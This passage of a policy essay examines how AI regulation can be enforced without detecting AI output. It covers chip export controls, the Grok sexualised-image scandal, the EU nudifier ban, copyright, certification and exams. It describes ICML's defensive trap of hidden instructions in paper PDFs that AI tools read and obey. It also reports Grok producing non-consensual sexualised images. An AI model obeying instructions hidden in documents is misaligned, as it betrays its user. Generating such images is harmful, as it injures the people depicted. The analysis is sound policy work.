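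In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme involving $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia. They allege that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and filled a warehouse with dummies to satisfy auditors. If so, the inspectors' usual method of counting boxes failed. A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act might have caught the fraud sooner, because a dummy can't sign a random number with a chip's secret key.

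These cases show that prosecutors can prove smuggling, but not that they catch most of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At around $30,000 each, the chips in Operation Gatekeeper would number only about 5,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and belonged to one developer, that developer could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 24 days. But smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, which makes a training run of that size much harder.

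Export controls probably slow Chinese developers and limit how many users they can serve, without keeping any particular ability out of their hands for long. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Z.ai has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, yet it made the open model that came closest to the leading models on hacking in AISI's test.

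### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to alter any posted photograph with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began replying to women's pictures with requests to show them in bikinis or less clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, far too many for victims to report one by one. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center itself estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

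Grok's own account had posted the pictures underneath the requests, so nobody needed a detector to establish where they came from. Regulators could immediately examine what the company had done.

In the EU, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2026). On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The provisions at issue mostly concern assessing and reducing risks (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*). The largest platforms must assess a feature with a critical effect on their risks before they launch it, so part of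 the case depends on documents.

In January, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into possible intimate image abuse and child abuse material. In February, it said the Act did not let it investigate pictures people made in the Grok app, which is separate from X. The Act regulates services where users share material with each other, so Ofcom could investigate use of the same model on X but not in the app.

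In the US, the states acted first because the federal duty on platforms to remove intimate images did not start until May. California's attorney general opened an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop making and distributing sexual images of people without their consent. A group of 35 attorneys general also demanded safeguards in a letter to the company.

X made two changes within about a week. It first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, which mostly meant that abusers had to pay. In mid-January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and would stop people from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* calls the geographic block obviously inadequate. Users can get around it with software that disguises their location,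 and a picture made where it is legal can reach the victim's country in minutes. The article concludes that X should have applied the block worldwide and that regulators should govern what a model can do as well as what people post.

Reuters tested the new limits later that month. Its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests. Grok had largely stopped posting such images in public replies, so pressure on the provider had reduced public abuse much more than private abuse.

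Nobody seems to have tracked how much of the demand moved to other tools. In mid-2025 the publication Indicator counted about 18.5 million monthly visitors across 85 "nudifier" sites. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports more than 38 million visits to ten such sites in October 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one visitor can make many visits. They are consistent with a growing market but don't show that Grok's users moved to these sites.

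Grok is a favourable case for controlling AI at the model level because one company ran it on its own servers and had business in Europe and America to protect. The company could change the model's behaviour for every user in a day, which nobody could have done with an open-weight model.

### The European ban on nudifiers

The outrage over Grok helped to produce a European Union ban on nudifiers, which is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has applied since 2 December 2026. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* quotes the MEP Michael McNamara describing it as the first explicit ban on nudifiers in EU law.

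It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two ways:

- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

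The rule on safeguards seems written with Grok in mind. A provider can no longer argue that its tool is general-purpose and its users are to blame. The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways to report abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that others report to them.

The ban gives open-weight developers more leeway. The original developer is not in breach if a user has to modify the model significantly before it can undress people in images, and what a developer must do about later circumvention depends partly on how it released the model. Anyone who adapts the model and offers it as a nudifying service becomes a provider and falls under the ban. But someone who runs the adapted model privately seems to fall outside it, leaving that use to national criminal law, because the ban on use applies only to deployers, a category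 that excludes private users.

On the first day of the EU ban, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites in Germany and Italy. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one site, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. One day is too soon to judge a ban, though the sites had four months' notice.

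The tests also showed that violations are hard to prove. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis used a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites he tested rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, so a nude picture of an invented woman doesn't violate it. Neither does one made from a volunteer's photograph, because she has agreed to the test. The article therefore suggests donated pictures and legal protection for testers, or full access to how the sites process what people upload.

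This difficulty is probably manageable. The preamble expects a service built to make nude images to collect reliable proof of consent, but most of these sites only have the user tick a box. An inspector could upload her own photograph from a stranger's account, as the Reuters reporters did, and see whether the site requires evidence that she agreed. The picture would be lawful, but a missing check would be good evidence against the site.

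The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* names national authorities and the AI Office as enforcers of the ban, and says that people can also go directly to court. But the Austrian Greens complained in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that Austria had still not named an authority on the day the ban began. Ireland's AI office, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, was then five months old.

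Authorities may therefore have more success pursuing the companies that keep these sites running. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. On the first day the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, which the companies can breach without making any AI images themselves.

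In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose going further by placing duties on payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifier beside the politician's portrait or biography. A gateway site contains no AI system, so the new ban doesn't obviously cover it.

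Pressure on hosts and payment firms would not affect the models either. At least two of the sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a user needs only an email address to get the first few pictures free. If the authorities closed all ten sites, a new operator could download a similar model and open an eleventh. The new site would still need customers, adverts and a way to take payment, and a regulator can make those expensive.

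### What upstream control costs

Controls that favour closed models also favour the companies that own them. AISI worries about open release, but notes that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and that no provider can change or withdraw the model it depends on. Researchers also need access to the weights for some safety work. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a trade-off in which spreading AI among more people may make rules harder to enforce. If a few companies held every capable model, regulators could enforce rules much more easily, but a government could also more easily decide who may use AI.

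Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Together, these points suggest that open models help organisations with good engineers more than those without.

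Identity checks on cloud customers would expose many harmless people to scrutiny. Banks, which Heim and colleagues take as a model, have a discouraging record. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group that wants fewer reporting duties, the median bank said authorities had followed up on about 4% of its reports. A cloud rule limited to runs near 10^26 operations would produce far fewer reports, because few customers can afford runs that large.

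Export controls impose their costs mostly on sellers and foreign buyers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion over the short-lived restrictions on its H20 chip. The nudifier ban is much more precise. It does not cover medical images, virtual fitting rooms that don't expose anyone, cartoons, or anything the person shown has agreed to. Its drafters could be this selective because they regulated what a finished system does.

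The costs would rise steeply if lawmakers extended compute thresholds from large models to small ones. A threshold low enough to cover a voice-cloning model like F5-TTS would be about 2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly $4,000 of rented computing. Thousands of university groups, start-ups and hobbyists spend that much on speech recognition, medical imaging or translation. Inspectors would have to examine all of them to find the few who clone voices for fraud, and a fraudster could still download a model released before the rule took effect.

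## Which regulatory aims survive without detection

Chip controls and licences can't stop a fraudster who downloaded a voice model last year, and a student can already get an essay past most detectors by running it through a rewriting tool. This section assumes that detection gets much worse, so that nobody can tell from a text, picture or recording in circulation whether AI made it. That is far from true today for ordinary English prose, but the assumption is useful because an aim that survives it doesn't depend on detector makers keeping up.

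### Harms that have a victim

Fraud and impersonation are no harder to prove without detection. In the accounts clerk's case, the director can testify that the video is false, the bank's records show the payment, and a detector wouldn't help the police find the person behind the fraud. Prevention is harder because the clerk can't tell by watching that the video is fake. But she can call the director back on a number she already has, and her employer can require a second signature on large payments.

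The aim of protecting people depicted in intimate images also survives almost intact, because victims can testify that they didn't consent. The exception is possession of child abuse images in the United States, where a case can still depend on whether the child is real.

Preventing dangerous capabilities doesn't depend on detection, because evaluators test the model itself. But open-weight models tend to match the leading closed ones within a year, and training keeps getting cheaper, so controls on developers mostly delay the spread of those capabilities.

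### Fair automated decisions

The aim of preventing hiring discrimination survives intact without AI detection, provided somebody can get the figures on who applied and who was interviewed. A job applicant who has only a rejection letter can't tell from its wording whether software or a person turned her down, but she may not need to know to claim discrimination. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to one employer, which interviews 100 of the men and 60 of the women. If sex made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The employer would need to explain the gap whether software or a person made the choices.

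The right to a human decision is harder to protect. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but a company can claim that an employee approved each one. An investigator then needs the company's records to check how carefully the employee reviewed them. If she approved 400 refusals in an hour, she spent an average of nine seconds on each, and it is hard to argue that she made the decisions herself. Without such records, the right is nearly unenforceable, and the AI Act's logging duties for recruitment tools won't apply until December 2027.

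### Telling the public what AI made

Without detection, labelling works only when those who make or publish AI content cooperate. Large providers can still mark their output, and broadcasters and advertisers can still label theirs, because they know how it was made. But viewers can infer little from a missing label. If one video in five is AI-made and half of those are labelled, one in nine unlabelled videos is still AI-made. That is lower than one in five, but still too high for viewers to trust a particular video because it has no label.

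Without detection, authorities can still require companies that openly offer chatbots to disclose that users are talking to a machine. When a bot poses as a lover on a dating app, authorities have to rely on fraud law.

Regulators could still protect trust in genuine recordings by helping people prove that they are real, though nobody could promise to expose fakes any more. An honest photographer with a signing camera could prove that a picture is real, once makers fix the faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found. A witness with an old phone would have to rely on the original file, her own testimony, and other people's recordings of the same event. This approach mostly fails for anonymous leaks. A whistleblower who secretly records a minister taking a bribe may be unable to sign the recording or testify about it without losing her anonymity, and the minister can call it a fake.

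### Elections and overloaded institutions

Without detection, regulators can only partly protect fair elections. They can still enforce rules about who paid for an advertisement, who placed a call and whether the caller ID was false. Since October 2025, for example, EU law has required political advertisements to name their sponsor, whatever tools the sponsor used. No similar rule works against an anonymous fake of a candidate that appears three days before the vote. The candidate can deny it, and perhaps sue for defamation months later. In the United States, courts struck down the laws on election deepfakes on grounds unrelated to detection, so better detection would not have saved them.

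Courts, journals and offices can still avoid being swamped without detecting AI output if they limit the number of submissions per person. arXiv can enforce a limit of two papers without knowing whether AI wrote them. Such limits also restrict honest authors who write a lot, and enforcing them requires some way to confirm that ten accounts aren't one person. Courts can't easily turn away a citizen's third claim of the month, but they can still penalise invented citations, which anyone can look up.

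### Copyright for human authors

Some rules depend on whether a person or an AI made the work. American copyright protects only what a person created, and this basic rule is now settled. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. A year later the Supreme Court declined to take the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

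The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the official account of which AI-assisted works qualify for copyright. According to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026), the Office holds that using AI as an assistant doesn't defeat copyright, that purely AI-generated material gets none, and that the harder cases in between depend on the facts. Prompts alone are not enough, because they convey ideas and the user can't control the output. A person who creatively selects, arranges or alters the output can hold copyright in that contribution.

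Two lawsuits test how much human work copyright requires when a picture is made partly with AI, and neither had produced a ruling by May 2026. Jason Allen wrote more than 600 prompts for the image generator Midjourney and finished the picture in Photoshop. Ankit Sahni fed his own photograph of a sunset into AI software and told it to imitate Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Sahni probably has the better argument, since the picture started as his own work and it is hard to say which part he should give up his claim to.

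Allen's case also shows how the Office finds out about AI use. He did not mention AI in his application, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, but officials already knew about the picture because its prize at the Colorado State Fair was well known. If he had lost the competition, he might well own the copyright today.

Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, argues that the rule itself gives copyright applicants a reason to hide their use of AI, because a producer who admits that AI did the creative work can lose the right to stop others copying it. The maximum criminal fine for a knowingly false application, $2,500, is too small to deter the owner of a successful film, but the threat of losing the copyright might be enough. Noti-Victor proposes that defendants in infringement suits invoke "copyright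 misuse", a doctrine against claiming more than one owns. If the court agrees, the owner can't enforce the copyright even in the parts that people made.

This remedy works only if someone discovers the AI use, but a lawsuit is a fairly good way to do that. The defendant has money at stake and can demand drafts, project files and chatbot logs, or question the people who worked on the film. The rule can therefore survive for works worth suing over. It does little to stop an owner from sending threatening letters to people who can't afford a lawyer.

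### Working records as evidence

Chinese courts have gone further in demanding evidence of how someone made a work. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because the claimant had configured the model and chosen the result. He still had to state which AI tool he had used, according to *China*, a case summary by the law firm CMS.

Two years later the same court heard a claim by Zhou, who said he had generated a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. He had no records from the time, so he used the software to recreate the picture during the case. The court called this an "after-the-fact simulation" and rejected his claim, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. A judge advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed.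 Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a general shift towards requiring rigorous records of how a work was made, and reports that a Shanghai court dismissed list-like prompts as mere ideas.

Zhou admitted using AI, so the court did not have to determine whether he had. A claimant who hides her use of AI will say she drew the picture by hand. An opponent can then ask for her sketches and layered files, but she could forge those with AI too. The Beijing court was right to distinguish records made at the time from later reconstructions, but the distinction helps most when someone other than the claimant kept the records, such as a cloud service that dates each version of a file.

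No one can demand drafts of everything, either. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, the Beijing court has also held that platforms that remove posts as suspected AI content must explain the algorithm's decision, particularly where it would be unreasonable to expect users to prove how they created the post. It would presumably be unreasonable to expect such proof for a two-line comment.

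The aim of reserving copyright for human authors survives if lawmakers and courts require anyone who claims protection to show what a person contributed, instead of trying to find and exclude AI work.

### Buyers who want human work

Noti-Victor is mainly concerned with the buyer. When Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* appeared in 2023, the public was furious to learn from its director that AI had produced the opening credits, though few viewers had noticed anything beforehand. Noti-Victor cites experiments in which people preferred art labelled as human-made even though they couldn't tell the difference by looking.

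In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's blind comparisons, the 131 ordinary readers consistently preferred AI writing to trained writers' work. But one of the writers in the study called non-disclosure a deception, because people buy a book expecting "another mind" behind it. That expectation is about where the work came from, so no test of quality can satisfy it.

Noti-Victor thinks the law should care about hidden AI authorship, even though sellers have never had to explain exactly how they make a book and a celebrity may hide a ghostwriter. He notes that a ghostwriter is at least human. He thinks art lets people understand themselves and others through another person's expression, and that hiding AI authorship reduces it to entertainment. He also points to buyers' concern for artists' jobs and to fans' attachment to particular performers. The consumer argument doesn't depend on his theory of art,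 which not everyone will accept. If people would refuse to pay for a work they knew was made by AI, and the seller hides its origin for that reason, the seller is profiting from their mistake.

The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* summarises four proposed remedies: industry certification, mandatory disclosure, FTC action against misleading omissions, and intellectual property lawsuits. Most of these increase the penalty for being caught without making detection more likely. Certification is the exception because it can produce evidence.

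The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, registers books as human-written without testing the manuscripts. An author pays $10 to register a book and signs a contract stating that people wrote the text. The contract allows spell-checking and minor editing by AI, and the Guild doesn't object to AI in research or brainstorming. Authors outside the Guild must prove their identity, and the Guild limits how many books one person can register in a year. Anyone can look up a title in a public database.

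In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman objects that a certificate based on the author's word means little. From conversations with small presses, she guesses that a quarter to a half of nonfiction works now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, and she worries more about respectable authors who aren't fully honest than about scammers. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, answers that most authors are honest, that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that much of the economy relies on contracts.

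A contract deters people only if somebody might prove a breach. Rasenberger says any lawsuit costs at least six figures. The Guild keeps about $8 of each $10 fee after the identity check, so it would need roughly 12,500 registrations to pay for one $100,000 case, before any other costs. The scheme is probably worth having for honest authors who want to say so publicly, but a dishonest author has little to fear unless an editor or a former partner reveals the breach.

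### What an organic label rests on

Organic food has had this problem for decades. An organic carrot can look exactly like any other, so the buyer relies on a label about how the farmer grew it. eCFR's *General requirements for certification*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, puts most of the checking on the farm:

- The farmer writes a plan for how the farm will operate, updates it every year and keeps records for at least five years.
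- An inspector visits every certified farm annually, with access to all of it, including the parts that aren't organic.
- The certifier also makes unannounced visits to at least 5% of its farms each year.
- The inspector checks a "mass balance", meaning that the organic goods sold don't exceed what the farm grew or bought.

Organic certification uses laboratory tests as a backstop. Under eCFR's *Inspection and testing of agricultural products to be sold or labeled*, certifiers need to sample only 5% of the farms they certify each year. If a residue exceeds 5% of the legal tolerance for that pesticide, nobody may sell the product as organic, and officials can investigate the cause. A regulator could use an AI detector similarly to choose which publishers to inspect.

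The farm inspections have failed badly at times. Randy Constant and his associates sold more than $120 million of ordinary grain as organic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). Another Iowa grower hid his use of banned treated seed from his certifier and sold over $6.5 million of grain, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, in *Sigourney man sentenced mail fraud and defrauding IRS*. In The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*, the food fraud researcher Doug Moyer says a market is "ripe for fraud" whenever buyers can't verify a claim about origin. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023) responded with stricter rules on unannounced inspections and other checks, which took effect in March 2023 with an implementation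 date of March 2024. Both frauds still ended in prison sentences, and proving them did not require testing the grain in a customer's silo.

Certifiers could inspect an animation studio in much the same way. A studio has a payroll, software licences, dated project files and staff who can talk to an inspector in private. For a mass balance, certifiers would compare its output with its working hours. If a studio with six illustrators delivered 4,000 finished paintings in a month, each illustrator would have produced more than 30 every working day, and the inspector would have reason to ask how the paintings were made.

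A novelist is much harder to inspect. She works alone at home, could plausibly write a book a year with or without AI, and could copy out a chatbot's draft by hand. A $10 fee would not cover the cost of a visit. Rules can therefore protect buyers who want human work when an organisation makes the work and wants the label enough to admit inspectors. When an individual author makes it, the rules protect buyers only if the author is willing to tell the truth.

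### Examinations

Bans on AI in examinations can still be enforced without detecting AI output if the examiner controls the room. The accountancy body ACCA moved its scheduled exams back to supervised centres from March 2026, except in countries without such centres, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Its chief executive said cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and ACCA called the rise of AI a "tipping point" for remote supervision, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

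In an exam centre, the supervisor has to prove that a candidate had a phone or an earpiece, and the wording of the answers doesn't matter. Having to attend a centre mainly burdens candidates who live far from one or preferred to sit the exam at home. ACCA has centres in more than 90 countries, which a small college can't match.

A dissertation takes months to write, so a university cannot watch the student throughout. It can ask her to defend the dissertation in person, which tests whether she understands the work but not whether she wrote it. For most purposes, understanding may be the more important thing to test. If the university wants to assess the writing itself, it will have to have her do some of it in a supervised room.

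### Hidden instructions in peer review

Conferences can't supervise their reviewers in person. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set in 2026 for reviewers who broke its AI rules. ICML had two policies for reviewers, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

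The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where an AI system would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so if both phrases appeared in a review, someone had almost certainly given the paper to an AI system. A person then checked each of these reviews, because the reviewer might only have been commenting on the hidden text.

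The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Some of these reviewers were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, and the conference rejected 497 papers because of 398 of them. The conference used no AI-text detector. The method proves that a reviewer broke a promise, which is much easier to defend than a judgement about prose style.

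The hidden-instruction trap is also easy to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste the PDF into an AI tool and copy out the answer. Another conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions later that year, and reviewers soon noticed. One computer scientist initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He says such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of copied AI reviews.

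The trap phrases at NeurIPS reportedly included "The claims of the paper", which many human reviewers would write unprompted. Phrases that common are weak evidence of AI use. A ban on AI in peer review can therefore be enforced mainly against careless reviewers, and other reviewers learn to look for the trap each time it is used.

### Which uses, not whether AI

Most institutions no longer ban AI outright, so proving that someone used it is not enough to prove a violation. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that institutions should ask whether the author or reviewer used AI in a way the rules allow, instead of whether the text contains AI writing. A reviewer who writes her own assessment and has a chatbot correct the English obeys most conferences' rules. Another who uploads a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot breaks them, even if he writes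 every word of the review himself. A detector would flag the first reviewer and miss the second.

They calculate that if 1% of 20,000 submissions break the rules, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 198 innocent authors and 160 guilty ones. This part of the argument is quickly becoming outdated. Desai and colleagues' results are consistent with a false positive rate of at most one in 2,000, and at that rate the detector would flag only about ten innocent authors.

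The objection about the target is much stronger. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that a model had only refined. If half of the 19,800 honest authors had their papers refined this way, as many conferences permit, and the detector flagged papers at the same rate as abstracts, it would flag about 7,900 people who had broken no rule. A more accurate detector of AI involvement would flag even more.

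Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want conferences to collect better evidence. Authors would declare which tool they used, for what task, and who checked the result. Reviewers would use an approved AI tool that keeps a log, so the conference wouldn't have to guess at their AI use from their prose. The conference would decide in advance what share of innocent people it is prepared to accuse. If it suspected someone, it would first ask for clarification, and it would impose a penalty only after people had reviewed the evidence and the accused had been able to answer it.

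They accept the objection that spam filters and rules on synthetic media still need to know whether a machine made something, but call this a special case that will matter less as AI assistance becomes routine. That seems right for journals but doubtful for deep fakes, where knowing whether a machine made the content is most of the problem. They also concede that policies are ambiguous, that people hide the tools they use, and that logs can be intrusive. They write that a conference that recorded reviewers' keystrokes would have "traded one governance failure for another".

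ICML's experience raises a more awkward objection. Finer rules are fairer than a total ban, but they give rule-breakers an excuse that a ban doesn't. The conference punished only reviewers who had accepted the ban. Under the other policy, a reviewer whose text contained the two phrases could say he had only asked for polishing. The approved tool's log can't show whether that is true, because he could have used a different chatbot.

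It may be better to ban AI use outright only on the few occasions when someone can supervise the work, and otherwise to hold people responsible for what they submit. The machine learning conference ICLR already does much of this. It requires authors to disclose AI use, but also holds them responsible for false claims and fabricated data whether or not they used AI. The responsibility rule would still work if nobody disclosed their AI use.

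### Rules compared

The last column of the table assumes that nobody can identify AI output once it circulates.

| Rule | Fact to prove | Enforcement point | What is left if detection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: marking duty, AI Act Article 50 | The system's output lacks a working mark | Provider | Inspectors can still sample the system, but viewers gain little |
| EU: deep-fake labels, Article 50 | AI made or altered a published item | Deployer | Voluntary compliance, provider logs and insiders |
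| EU: duties on models above 10^25 operations | Computation used, or missing tests and reports | Developer | Everything |
| EU: ban on nudifiers | The system makes such images without adequate safeguards | Provider | Everything |
| EU: Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and causal link | Manufacturer | Claims where the victim knows which product was involved |
| US: chip export controls | Where the chip went, and that there was no licence | Exporter | Everything |
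| US: Chip Security Act (proposed) | Whether the exporter's chips support location checks | Exporter | Everything |
| US: MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release without approval | Developer | Everything |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Valid request, and image still online after 48 hours | Platform | Everything |
| US: FTC rule on fake reviews | The reviewer doesn't exist or never used the product | Business | Payment and sales records |
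| US: human authorship in copyright | What a person contributed | Copyright Office and courts | Applicants' statements, and working records in a lawsuit |
| California: SB 942 | Missing hidden disclosure or detection tool | Provider | Inspectors can still sample the system, but viewers gain little |
| California: SB 53 | Safety framework missing or ignored | Developer | Everything, though proof often needs a whistleblower |
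| China: visible and hidden labels | The service's output lacks them | Provider | Inspectors can still sample the service, but viewers gain little |
| China: flagging suspected AI content | The platform failed to flag a suspicious item | Platform | Surviving metadata and uploaders' own declarations |
| China: filing before launch | The service has no filing number | Provider | Everything |
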